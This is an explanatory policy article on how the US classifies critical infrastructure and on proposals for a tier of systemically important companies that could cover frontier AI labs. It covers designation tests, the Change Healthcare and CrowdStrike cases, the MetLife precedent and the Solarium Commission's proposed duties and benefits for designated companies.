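# Systemically important critical infrastructure and frontier AI labs

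## How the United States sorts critical infrastructure, and why some wanted a top tier

Systemically important critical infrastructure, or SICI, is a category that the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed in March 2020 for the facilities, systems and assets whose failure would do the country the most damage. The commission, which Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy, wanted the owners to accept security duties that other companies do not have. In return, the government would give them intelligence about threats, help during attacks and some protection from lawsuits. Congress considered versions of this bargain in 2021 and 2022 but enacted none of them. The executive branch has kept priority lists of important companies, but only part of the bargain applies to the companies on them.

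Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made the idea newly relevant. Some people in Washington want AI to become a critical infrastructure sector. A small, specially treated group of companies (the tier, for short) would be another way to cover the labs. Comparing the two options requires knowing what a sector is, what membership does for a company, and why some people who worked on the problem wanted something narrower.

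### What the law counts as critical

The usual federal definition of critical infrastructure comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section defines the term as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

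Under this definition, a power plant or a payment network qualifies because of what would follow if it stopped working, regardless of who owns it or how likely an attack is. Congress set no threshold in deaths, dollars or customers. The definition does not mention sectors either. They appear only in the findings near the top of the section, where Congress gave telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transportation as examples of the networks that business and government rely on.

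### Sixteen sectors and their lead agencies

Presidents set out the sectors in directives. There are 16, each a group of industries, and each has a lead department or agency called its sector risk management agency. The table follows the list in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
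| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

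A sector is a framework for cooperation between companies and the government, and companies largely identify themselves as members. The lead agency shares threat information with members, assesses the sector's risks and writes a plan for managing those risks. Each sector has had a council of government officials and a matching council for industry. From 2006, a Department of Homeland Security charter allowed the two sides to meet privately, without following the open-meeting rules that normally apply to federal advisory committees.

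The department ended that arrangement in March 2025. It did not propose a replacement until July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*), and it was still setting up the new structure that September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The partnerships did not end in 2025, but for at least a year companies had less legal protection when they spoke frankly about their own weaknesses.

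Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA leads eight sectors itself and coordinates the agencies that lead the others. According to the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, its coordinating role includes assessing risks that cross sector lines, guiding the lead agencies in writing their plans, and advising the president on whether the list of sectors should change.

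CISA mainly offers private companies free help. It scans networks for vulnerabilities, monitors for intrusions, circulates warnings and sends advisers to inspect sites. It has little power to compel companies to act. It can issue binding security orders to federal agencies, but not to private companies. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to identify who runs a vulnerable system it finds online. In 2022 Congress told it to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, and according to Geller, it was still finalizing the rule in September 2026. It also enforced security standards at chemical plants until July 2023, when they lapsed after the Senate blocked an extension that the House had passed 409 to 1.

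Binding rules exist in the parts of the system where Congress has given a regulator the authority. For example, the Secretary of Energy can order grid operators to take emergency measures during a declared grid security emergency. But Jhangiani and Kennis (2021), in *Protecting the Critical of Critical*, found inconsistent cybersecurity requirements both between and within sectors, and cited information technology as a sector with no federal regulator of its own. This gap directly affects AI developers, since software companies belong to that sector.

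The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 showed that CISA can be slow to learn of an attack when reporting is voluntary. Criminals used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the company shut the country's largest refined fuel pipeline for several days. Jhangiani and Kennis write that six days passed before CISA received any notification it could pass on to other companies at risk. The agency's acting director at the time doubted that Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not brought the two together.

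### Functions that cross sector lines

Another weakness of sectors is that they group companies by industry, while failures often spread from one industry to another. In April 2019 CISA published a second way to sort infrastructure, by national critical functions. CISA's *National Critical Functions* defines these as functions of government and business so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating national effect. This definition resembles the 2001 one but applies to activities rather than things. It also covers a system that keeps running but produces wrong results, which the 2001 phrase "incapacity or destruction" captures less well.

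CISA's list has 55 functions in four groups: connect, distribute, manage and supply. Electric utilities, which belong to the energy sector, perform the function "Distribute Electricity." But a utility's control room reaches substations over lines that a communications company may run, using software from the information technology sector, and its transformers come from the critical manufacturing sector. If any of these suppliers fails badly enough, customers may lose power even though the utility has done nothing wrong. Of these four sectors, the Department of Energy leads only energy. An analyst who starts from the function can follow the dependencies across all of them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2022 that CISA officials intended the functions to help assess how a failure in one system might cascade across the 16 sectors.

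Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director in 2026, made the same point using a port as an example. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) quotes him explaining that if a port is especially important to the country, CISA must talk to its operator and also to its energy provider, its telecommunications provider and others. The functions help officials see these dependencies, but they place no duty on the companies involved and do not by themselves determine whom CISA should call first.

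### Too much that is critical

The federal government has struggled for two decades to decide which infrastructure to prioritize. After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security tried to compile a national database of critical assets, largely by asking states to nominate them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed subway stations individually. The department's inspector general concluded that many entries had no apparent importance and found no assurance that the database included the assets that were important.

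Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. By May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, with 88 in the top category. It depended on state governments, many of which had lost interest. GAO found that from fiscal year 2017 on, no more than 14 of 56 states and territories had sent updates in any one year. CISA and others told GAO that the results were of little use. GAO also wanted the selection process to reflect current threats such as cyberattacks.

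Thousands of companies have some claim to be critical, and even a fully staffed CISA could not give that many detailed intelligence and close attention. The agency lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In June 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security promised to fill about 600 jobs there, and by September some 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances.

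Four weeks after the pipeline attack began, Representative John Katko, then the senior Republican on the House Committee on Homeland Security, put the complaint in its best-known form. In a June 3 statement, he repeated the saying "If everything is critical, nothing is critical" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Katko*, 2021). Katko distinguished two jobs for Congress, settling the "what" and the "who." Several bills already dealt with the "what," meaning the incidents that companies would have to report. The "who" was still open, and Katko saw value in using SICI to settle it, provided that industry could understand the selection process and take part in it.

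Jhangiani and Kennis, who worked for the Solarium Commission at the time, made the case more forcefully. They argued that the term "critical infrastructure" had become too broad to be meaningful because no law gave it enforceable limits. They also argued that capable adversaries such as Russia and China look for targets where one intrusion has the widest effect, so a defender with limited means should concentrate on the same targets. The Section 9 list, which President Obama ordered in 2013, was an earlier attempt to do that, but it gave the listed companies no new benefits or obligations.

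The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is harder than it sounds because someone has to know in advance which places matter most. The Congressional Research Service traces this difficulty to the Second World War, when Allied planners struggled to find the few factories whose loss would cripple the German war economy, which often absorbed even strikes that hit their targets. A site can also matter more than planners expect. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan nearly brought down a whole gas distribution system. The governor begged residents to turn down their thermostats, and automakers stopped production. Few people drawing up a national list would have thought of that station, and on a mild day its loss might have passed almost unnoticed.

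For such reasons, one school of infrastructure policy relies less on ranking assets and more on spare capacity and recovery plans, so that no single asset matters so much. American policy has long mixed the two approaches, and a top tier does not rule out building redundancy elsewhere. But the Michigan fire does count against any list that officials never update.

### The Solarium Commission

The proposal for a top tier came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), which had unusually good access to Congress. Congress created it through the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, and it was named after Project Solarium, a strategy exercise under President Eisenhower. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, chaired it. The other members were legislators, executive branch officials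 and experts from outside government. After more than 300 interviews, the commission published its report in March 2020, with over 75 recommendations and an appendix of draft bills so that members of Congress could act quickly.

The government did act on many of the commission's recommendations. The commission had asked for a National Cyber Director in the White House, and Congress created the office in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, as Ma (2025) notes in *Top 5 Recommendations for the Trump Administration and Congress*. In the commission's successor project, Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, judged that the government had fully carried out about 35 percent of the original 82 recommendations and was close to completing another 34 percent. The first figure had been 48 percent a year earlier, so some reforms once counted as complete no longer were.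 These assessments come from people with a stake in the commission's legacy, though their reporting of the decline suggests they weren't trying to flatter it. The overall record is strong for a Washington commission, which makes the failure to enact the tier more interesting than if most of the recommendations had been ignored.

### Where frontier AI labs stand

Frontier AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no sector of their own. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) counted the same 16 sectors in August 2026, with AI absent, and covered a campaign to add it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published on December 3, still treats AI as a technology that the existing sectors use. It describes how AI is becoming essential to running the power grid and communications networks, while AI itself needs data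 centers, electricity, water and telecommunications.

Federal officials have made a similar distinction between the labs and the infrastructure. In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group included the developers as makers of powerful tools and the hospitals, banks and energy networks as the parties in need of protection.

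The law could still cover the labs even though AI has no sector of its own. The information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official whom Johnson interviewed, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, through either a new sector or an existing one. The 2001 definition depends only on the consequences of a loss, so a model or a data center could meet it today if losing it would be debilitating enough.

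## What makes a company systemically important

A model or data center could meet the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure without making its owner systemically important. The federal definition of systemic importance comes from NSM-22, the national security memorandum that President Biden signed in April 2024. Under it, CISA identifies organizations that control critical infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The potential harm must be national in scale and spread from the company's own systems to other organizations that depend on them.

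A company's size is a poor guide to its systemic importance. If a national supermarket chain closed for a week, its shareholders would lose money, but most of its customers could buy food elsewhere. A much smaller company can matter more if thousands of organizations depend on it for their work and have no alternative.

In practice, the standard for ordinary critical infrastructure is lower than the standard for systemic importance. A town's water utility belongs to one of the 16 sectors, and its failure would be an emergency for the town, but the next town would still have water. Few town utilities would meet a strict reading of the 2001 definition, which requires a debilitating effect on the nation. Officials have applied the definition much more loosely, for example by including petting zoos in the old asset database.

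Systemic importance depends on how much harm a company's failure would cause, not on how likely that failure is. Risk, by contrast, includes both. NSM-22 defines it as the potential for an unwanted outcome, "as determined by its likelihood and the consequences." A well-defended company that no one has ever attacked can therefore be systemically important. If likelihood counted, a company with strong defenses could drop off the list and lose the duties that helped keep those defenses strong. Officials would also have to revise the list whenever attackers changed targets.

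### How the tests compare

The idea of a systemically important company has been worded in at least six ways since 2020. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission gave the first in its March 2020 report. The commission's *Legislative Proposals*, published that July, included a bill written by its staff, and the commission later produced another draft built on national critical functions. Representative Katko introduced the *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act* in October 2021. In July 2022, Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat and member of the commission, offered the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–54*, which would have added a tier for such companies to the annual defense policy bill. NSM-22 gave another wording in 2024.

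| Text | What officials designate | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Solarium report, March 2020 | Entities responsible for key systems and assets | Disruption "could have cascading, destabilizing effects" on security, the economy, or public health and safety |
| Staff draft, July 2020 | A function, facility, system or asset | Damage or unauthorized access "could reasonably result in" mass casualties or prolonged evacuations, catastrophic economic damage, or severe degradation of defense and security capabilities |
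| Later commission draft | A facility, system or asset, and through it the owner | "the consequences an entity's impairment would have" on national critical functions |
| Katko's bill, 2021 | An "element" of critical infrastructure | Likelihood that disruption or compromise would be debilitating; effects on other infrastructure and on national critical functions; benefit of closer coordination with the government |
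| Langevin's amendment, 2022 | An entity | Consequences of disruption for national critical functions; capacity to work with CISA; "role and prominence within critical supply chains"; any other appropriate factors |
| NSM-22, 2024 | An organization | Potential for disruption or malfunction to cause nationally significant, cascading harm |

The July 2020 draft set the strictest standard. An interruption of life-sustaining services would count only if it could cause "an extraordinary number of fatalities" or mass evacuations that kept people away for a long time. Economic damage would have to be catastrophic, such as the failure of a financial market, the loss of cloud computing or a sustained stoppage of a transportation system. The draft gave no numerical thresholds, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had to decide how many deaths met the standard.

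The commission's later draft dropped the list of harms and made consequences for national critical functions the only criterion. That would have let officials follow effects across sectors, but it set no minimum severity, so keeping the tier small would have depended on a cap on the number of companies.

Langevin's amendment kept the question about consequences and added other kinds of considerations, including a company's capacity for "operational collaboration" with CISA, meaning joint work such as planning defenses and handling attacks. This is a sensible way to decide where CISA should spend its time, but it does not measure importance. Two companies whose failure would do equal damage could be assessed differently because one has a better security team, even though the company with the weaker team probably needs the help more.

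Under Katko's bill, CISA's director would have weighed the "likelihood" that a disruption, once it happened, would have a debilitating effect, not the likelihood of an attack. Under the July 2020 draft, by contrast, officials would have considered adversaries' intentions and the attractiveness of targets, among other factors, in risk assessments of each sector. The Secretary would have had to consider these assessments when designating, but could have designated only on the basis of the listed harms.

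The theft of sensitive data is not enough by itself to meet any of the six tests. The commission's report named three kinds of function that should guide designation: those that support national security, government or the military; essential economic functions and the distribution of goods; and those that support public health and safety. Copying records while leaving everything running does not disrupt any of these functions. In the July 2020 draft, unauthorized access counts only if it could lead to one of the listed harms. For example, a theft of military secrets might qualify by degrading defense capabilities, but a theft of customer records would not.

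Jhangiani and Kennis described a further trigger, the "widespread compromise or malicious intrusion" of technologies across the cyber ecosystem. Neither the report's recommendation nor the staff draft includes it. Even this trigger concerns how far intruders spread, not how sensitive the stolen material is. Data theft came up in the debate over Langevin's amendment as an objection. According to a 2022 article by GARP, an association of risk managers, bank trade groups feared that hackers might steal the details companies would have to report to CISA.

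### Assets, companies and functions

The texts also differ on what officials should designate. If a company runs a payment network, a chain of warehouses and an advertising business, officials could designate the payment network, and the duties would apply to that network alone. Jhangiani and Kennis preferred this approach because it makes clear what needs protection. But it requires officials to know which systems matter inside each company, and often they do not. President Obama's 2013 order did not limit the Section 9 list to companies, yet it became a list of companies. Jhangiani and Kennis thought this was probably because companies are easier to identify than components.

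Designating the company gives the government an organization that can receive intelligence, be reached in an emergency and certify that it meets a standard. But the duties may also apply to parts of the company, such as warehouses and advertising, where they do little good.

Designating a function is the broadest approach. Under the July 2020 draft, the Secretary could have designated a function and then notified the owner of every facility, system or asset that it covered. This would include operators that matter only as a group, such as dozens of small companies that together clear a large share of payments. It would also make the tier bigger, which works against the purpose of singling out the most important infrastructure.

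The drafters were inconsistent about whether systemically important infrastructure means a company or a particular facility, system or asset. The commission's later draft defines systemically important critical infrastructure as a facility, system or asset, but has the Secretary designate "entities." Langevin's amendment designates entities, yet its appeal clause refers to the designation of "a facility, system, or asset." NSM-22 lists organizations, while CISA's summary describes the entities as the infrastructure itself. A company would need a consistent definition to know whether its duties cover one control room or its whole business.

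### What makes a failure spread

The official texts describe widespread harm without explaining what produces it. That depends largely on substitutability, how easily customers can switch to another supplier or do without. Concentration, the share of an activity that depends on one company or product, is different. A company with half the market may be easy to replace if switching takes an hour, while one with 5 percent may be irreplaceable to its customers if switching takes a year. But high concentration does make substitution harder, since rivals rarely have enough spare capacity to take on half a market at short notice.

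A cascade occurs when one organization's failure causes failures in others. In *Why defining and securing systemically important critical infrastructure is so vital*, a World Economic Forum article, Joshi and Beato reserve the label "systemically important" for enterprises "like power and telecoms" that others need in order to run. Their example of mobile phone networks also shows why recovery time matters. Emergency services in many countries rely on the same networks as everyone else. Few of the base stations have standby generators, and those generators last a day or two at most. A station with a generator would keep working through a three-hour power cut, but a three-day cut would shut it down and leave the emergency services without phones.

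Harm starts to spread when customers' reserves of power, stock or cash run out before the service is restored or they can switch to another. Recovery time therefore matters in relation to how long customers can cope without the service.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, proposed more technical measures in November 2021. According to GARP, she suggested classifying companies by "economic centrality, network centrality and logical dominance" in the national critical functions. Economic centrality presumably means how much economic activity passes through a company, and network centrality how many other organizations connect through it. Logical dominance seems to refer to control over software or data that other systems rely on. These measures suit concentration and cascade well, but none directly captures substitutability or recovery time. None of the six tests names either one, though words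 such as "prolonged" and "sustained" in the July 2020 draft hint at recovery time.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between health care providers and insurers. In February 2024, criminals entered its network through a remote access portal that lacked multifactor authentication. They released ransomware on February 21, and the company disconnected its systems. It began restoring its main claims software on March 18, and some services took months longer.

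Change handled about 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three patient records. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, the American Hospital Association found that 94 percent had suffered financially and 74 percent saw effects on patient care. Two-thirds said switching to another claims processor was difficult. Many providers ran short of cash, and UnitedHealth lent them close to $9 billion, so the parent company's wealth helped contain the cascade. Change itself was much smaller, with revenue of about $3.5 billion in its last full year as an independent company, around 1 percent of UnitedHealth's 2023 revenue.

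Officials could have identified Change Healthcare as systemically important before it was attacked. In February 2022, two years before the attack, the Justice Department sued to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change, and a senior department official called it a "critical data highway" that carried about half of Americans' health insurance claims each year. This public evidence of concentration came from antitrust lawyers rather than from the officials responsible for protecting infrastructure. The Section 9 list is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Change was on it.

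Change Healthcare easily fits Langevin's criteria and those of NSM-22, but it less clearly fits those of the July 2020 draft. The outage delayed care across the country without causing anything like a mass casualty event, and it is debatable whether claims processing is a critical technology service. The attackers also stole data on about 190 million people, more than half the population, but that theft alone would not have met any of the six tests.

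### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash and fail to restart. No one had attacked the company. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by July 25.

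A simple measure of concentration would have missed the danger of the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The crashed devices were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Substitutability would also have been misleading, because several rivals sold similar products and a customer could have replaced CrowdStrike's Falcon software with one of them in an ordinary year. Customers could not do so on the morning of the outage, because a computer that cannot start cannot install a competitor's software. For software that can stop a machine from working, officials would need to measure substitutability over hours rather than the length of a contract.

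It is less clear that anyone would have picked CrowdStrike in advance. The July 2020 draft barred designating commercial information technology products and services that support them, including maintenance. The Section 9 list had a similar exemption. Jhangiani and Kennis called that exemption a mistake, citing the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. They wrote that the commission's proposal would remove the exemption, although the previous year's staff draft had kept much of it. The commission's later draft has no such bar.

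Langevin's main criterion covers disruption to a system "under an entity's control." CrowdStrike's own systems kept working while its customers' computers crashed, so his criterion on supply chains would have fitted better. NSM-22 fits the case best because it covers malfunction as well as disruption. An official might have been more likely to identify CrowdStrike by asking which single supplier could stop airlines and hospitals on the same morning than by looking for large companies or large market shares.

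### The financial precedent

The label "systemically important" comes from finance, where regulators have had to defend their criteria in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Under section 113 of the act, two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the Secretary, can vote to put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. They can do so if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could.

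In guidance adopted in April 2012, FSOC grouped its considerations under six headings: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation. It first screened for companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five thresholds for debt or exposure. The cyber proposals contain no test this specific. FSOC still considers substitutability. Its *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023) lists the loss of a critical service with no ready substitute as one way trouble can spread.

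The Council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation. The Council's guidance had made a company's vulnerability to distress part of the analysis, but with MetLife the Council assumed distress and asked what would follow. It had also said it would show severe damage to the wider economy, but it never projected the losses. Collyer also faulted the Council for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife.

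The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018. The other three companies lost the label without a court ruling. GE Capital sold most of its business and lost the designation in 2016, and the Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. The Council has not designated a company in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

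Since the ruling, the Council's approach has changed with each administration. Its 2019 guidance prioritized regulating risky activities across the market. The Council would designate a company only if that approach could not deal with the risk and the expected benefits justified the costs (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). It also committed to assessing how likely the company was to get into distress. In November 2023 the Council replaced this guidance and dropped those commitments. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring them. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the proposal would also have the Council consider impediments to economic growth for the first time. The Treasury's account of the September 29 meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions no vote on a final version. The 2023 guidance remains in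 effect until the Council adopts one.

The MetLife case bears directly on how Congress might word a cyber tier. Congress could defensibly leave likelihood out of the test, but it would have to do so explicitly in the law. The word "likelihood" in Katko's bill would have let a company argue that CISA must first show that a serious disruption was probable.

Langevin's amendment had a different weakness. It would have let the Secretary consider any other factors the Secretary "determines appropriate." Dodd-Frank similarly lets the Council consider any other risk-related factors it "deems appropriate," and Collyer, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision on power plant pollution, held that this wording required the Council to consider cost. Langevin presumably meant to give officials freedom, but a court might have read his phrase as requiring them to justify the cost of each designation. No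 appeals court reviewed Collyer's interpretation, so another court could decide differently.

Some designations are much easier to defend. In 2012 the Council designated eight financial market utilities, such as the clearing houses that guarantee trades, under another part of Dodd-Frank, and no comparable court fight followed. Each performs a defined function that its users cannot easily move elsewhere. MetLife competed with many other insurers, and the case for designating it depended on a series of predictions about how markets would react if it failed. Change Healthcare, which ran a clearinghouse for medical claims, resembles the market utilities, while CrowdStrike had many competitors and, before its July 2024 outage, could have made much the same argument as MetLife.

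## The bargain the Solarium Commission proposed

Being labeled systemically important gives a company no benefits or obligations unless a law attaches them to the label. President Obama's Section 9 list came with neither, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission set out to fill that gap in its March 2020 report.

The commission's recommendation 5.1 asks Congress to write the category of systemically important critical infrastructure into law and attach both duties and support to it. Homeland Security would identify the systems behind the most important national functions. The president would publish the names of the companies responsible for them but keep the systems themselves classified. The companies would have to join federal programs for sharing information and assessing risk, and certify that they met security standards. In return, they would receive intelligence warnings and protection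 from lawsuits over certain attacks, and could request faster federal help after an attack. Defense contractors would have separate rules because of their existing relationship with the government.

### From recommendation to draft law

The commission's staff turned the recommendation into a bill in July 2020. The executive director wrote in a cover letter that the commissioners had neither edited nor approved the text, although the commission said in a press release that the staff's drafts represented the commissioners' consensus. A substantially different bill later replaced the staff's, and the commission's *Model Legislative Text* still lists recommendation 5.1 among the proposals awaiting enactment.

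The commission's later draft is the fullest version of the bargain, but it is unfinished. Its definition of a federal agency that regulates infrastructure security breaks off after the word "means." The section on voluntary technical assistance contains only a heading and five stray characters.

Much of the wording is older than the commission. The U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), a bill Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins sponsored, had most of the same mechanisms. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have designated infrastructure, and its owners would have had to prove each year that they met performance requirements or pay civil penalties. Owners would have received much less in return. The bill would have required the Secretary to develop a procedure for keeping them informed of threats, but it set no deadline for any warning, and it would have protected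 compliant owners only from punitive damages.

That July, Lieberman introduced a new version built around a voluntary program with incentives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.3414 CRS Summary* (2012). The bill failed in November, when 51 senators voted to end debate, nine short of the 60 needed. The Solarium Commission's proposal kept most of the 2012 duties and offered companies much more in return.

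### Choosing the companies

Under the later draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security would choose the companies based on how their impairment would affect national critical functions. The Secretary would have 12 months from enactment to set procedures, after consulting the sectors' lead agencies, the National Cyber Director and the since-abolished council through which companies and officials met privately. The Secretary would then designate companies on a rolling basis, with no deadline for the first.

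Within 30 days of designating a company, the Secretary would have to tell it which facility, system or asset led to the designation, and why. The Secretary would also have to give the names of designated companies to internet carriers and cloud providers. The proposal does not explain this second requirement, which was presumably meant to let cloud providers know which of their customers were most important to the country.

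The tier could hold no more than 120 companies, or seven or eight per sector on average. The cap applied to companies rather than assets, so one company could have many designated systems. After four years the Secretary could raise the cap by up to half, to 180, but would first have to consult the National Cyber Director and publish the new number. The Secretary could raise it again every four years, each time by up to half of the previous cap, so it could reach 270 after eight years and 405 after twelve without another vote in Congress.

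A cap forces officials to rank companies, which the old asset database never did. But the cutoff is arbitrary. If 130 companies met the test, ten would have neither the duties nor the support, and they could not appeal because the Secretary had never designated them.

The Secretary would keep a register of the designated companies, their important systems and the people to call in an emergency, and would review every entry at least once a year. The companies' names could not be classified, though the rest of the register could be. Customers, investors and insurers would therefore know which companies had to meet the standards, which they cannot learn from the Section 9 list because it is secret. Foreign intelligence services would see the names too, but they could probably guess most of them.

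A company that objected to designation could present evidence to the Secretary and then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which struck down MetLife's designation in 2016. It would have to comply with the duties in the meantime. A company could also contest its removal from the tier. This right suggests that the drafters expected the support to be valuable, since few companies would contest removal if designation brought only burdens.

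### What designated companies would owe

A new oversight council, chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security, would write the security standards. Each of the 16 sectors would have one vote, and the head of an agency that regulates the sector's security would cast it. Adopting a standard would require a majority that included the chair, so the Secretary could block a standard but not impose one alone. The council would resemble the Financial Stability Oversight Council, except that the financial council picks companies, while this one would write the standards and the Secretary would pick the companies.

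Because the definition is missing and information technology has no security regulator, it is unclear who would cast that sector's vote. If a finished definition had treated lead agencies as regulators, the Secretary might have controlled half the votes as well as the veto, because the Secretary's department is the sole lead agency for eight sectors.

Under the later draft, the council's standards would apply to every designated company, whatever its sector or technology, and would have to be stricter than those for other companies. Standards that fit both a pipeline and a stock exchange are likely to be general. The Secretary could add requirements for a particular sector, but only with the consent of its lead agency and its security regulator. This would keep Homeland Security from overriding specialists, but also let a reluctant regulator block any requirement beyond the common minimum.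 The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's July 2020 draft instead had performance tiers that reflected a company's size, resources and experience in security.

Once the council had issued standards, the Secretary would have 12 months to write binding rules. Each company would then have to:

- put in place security measures that satisfied the standards, and tell the Secretary and its regulators what they were;
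- keep up-to-date plans for responding to an attack and continuing to operate; and
- certify in writing every year that its measures were in place and sufficient.

The council itself would have no deadline, so the duties might not begin for years. The July 2020 draft had required rules within a year of enactment.

The Secretary could assess a company in response to a specific risk, intelligence about a threat, or a reasonable suspicion that it was breaking the rules, so the government would not have to rely on the company's own certificate. The company would have to give the assessors reasonable access and would receive a copy of their findings.

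The council could also require companies, through CISA, to report on their defenses and supply chains. Where possible, the reports would include a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. CISA would have to use existing reports wherever it could. The supply chain reports may be the most valuable to the government of all the companies' duties. If 40 of the 120 companies depended on the same obscure supplier, CISA could notice it from the reports, while the companies themselves would be unlikely to.

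Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, though the draft sets no amounts. A company's existing regulator would normally bring the case. The Secretary of Homeland Security would step in if no other federal agency regulated the company, if the regulator asked for help, or if the regulator failed to act after the Secretary asked it to. Homeland Security would usually enforce the rules against software companies, including AI developers. Private parties could not sue to enforce the rules.

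If a company showed that compliance would not substantially improve the security of its designated system, the Secretary would have to excuse it from the required measures and the yearly certificate. The company would have to show this again at least every three years. The July 2020 draft also exempted systems that were already secure enough and let the president exempt whole sectors that other agencies regulated well, but the later draft has neither exemption.

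The July 2020 draft required companies to report incidents, and a version that Jhangiani and Kennis described in June 2021 gave them 72 hours to do so. The later draft does not list reporting among companies' duties and makes it only a condition of the liability limit. The drafters may have left the duty to a separate reporting law, which Congress passed in 2022.

### What the government would owe

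The government's most specific promises concern intelligence sharing. Under the later draft, the Director of National Intelligence would have to share information about a credible threat with the company concerned within five days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the threat was imminent. The July 2020 draft had allowed 30 days for ordinary threats and required only "prompt" sharing for imminent ones.

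The shorter deadline of 24 hours is weaker than it looks because it would start only when the Director determined that a threat was imminent, which could be after an analyst first saw the evidence. The Director could also withhold information on national security grounds if the Secretary and the National Cyber Director agreed, but would have to review such decisions at least every three months.

Jhangiani and Kennis wrote that intelligence agencies also often do not know what information companies need, or will not share it for fear of exposing their sources. A small company can use only general warnings, while one with a large security team can act on details about a threat to a particular supplier or technology. The draft would therefore have the Director ask companies at least every two years what information they need, identify the technologies and suppliers that many of them share, and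 adjust intelligence collection to fill the gaps.

If a designated company was attacked, the Secretary would have to contact it promptly, stay in touch and give it priority for voluntary help, though priority would not guarantee that help was available. The Secretary would also have to warn other designated companies at risk within 14 days, without naming the victim. That limit is more than twice the delay that Jhangiani and Kennis criticized after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

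The Secretary would regularly rehearse emergency plans with the companies to test the plans and settle who does what in a major attack. Federal officials who plan joint cyber defenses would, where feasible, involve designated companies first.

The companies' promises would be easier to enforce than the government's. A company that broke the rules could be fined, but if the government missed an intelligence deadline, the company's only remedy would be whatever pressure Congress applied after reading the Director's annual report. The draft also provides no money for the extra work, part of which would fall on CISA, an agency that has since shrunk.

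### The liability limit

For many companies, the most valuable part of the bargain would be protection from lawsuits. Under the later draft, no one could sue a designated company for harm that a cyber incident directly or indirectly caused, provided that the company:

- had put in place security measures that satisfied the standards;
- had filed its annual certificate or held an exemption;
- was complying with the standards at the time of the incident; and
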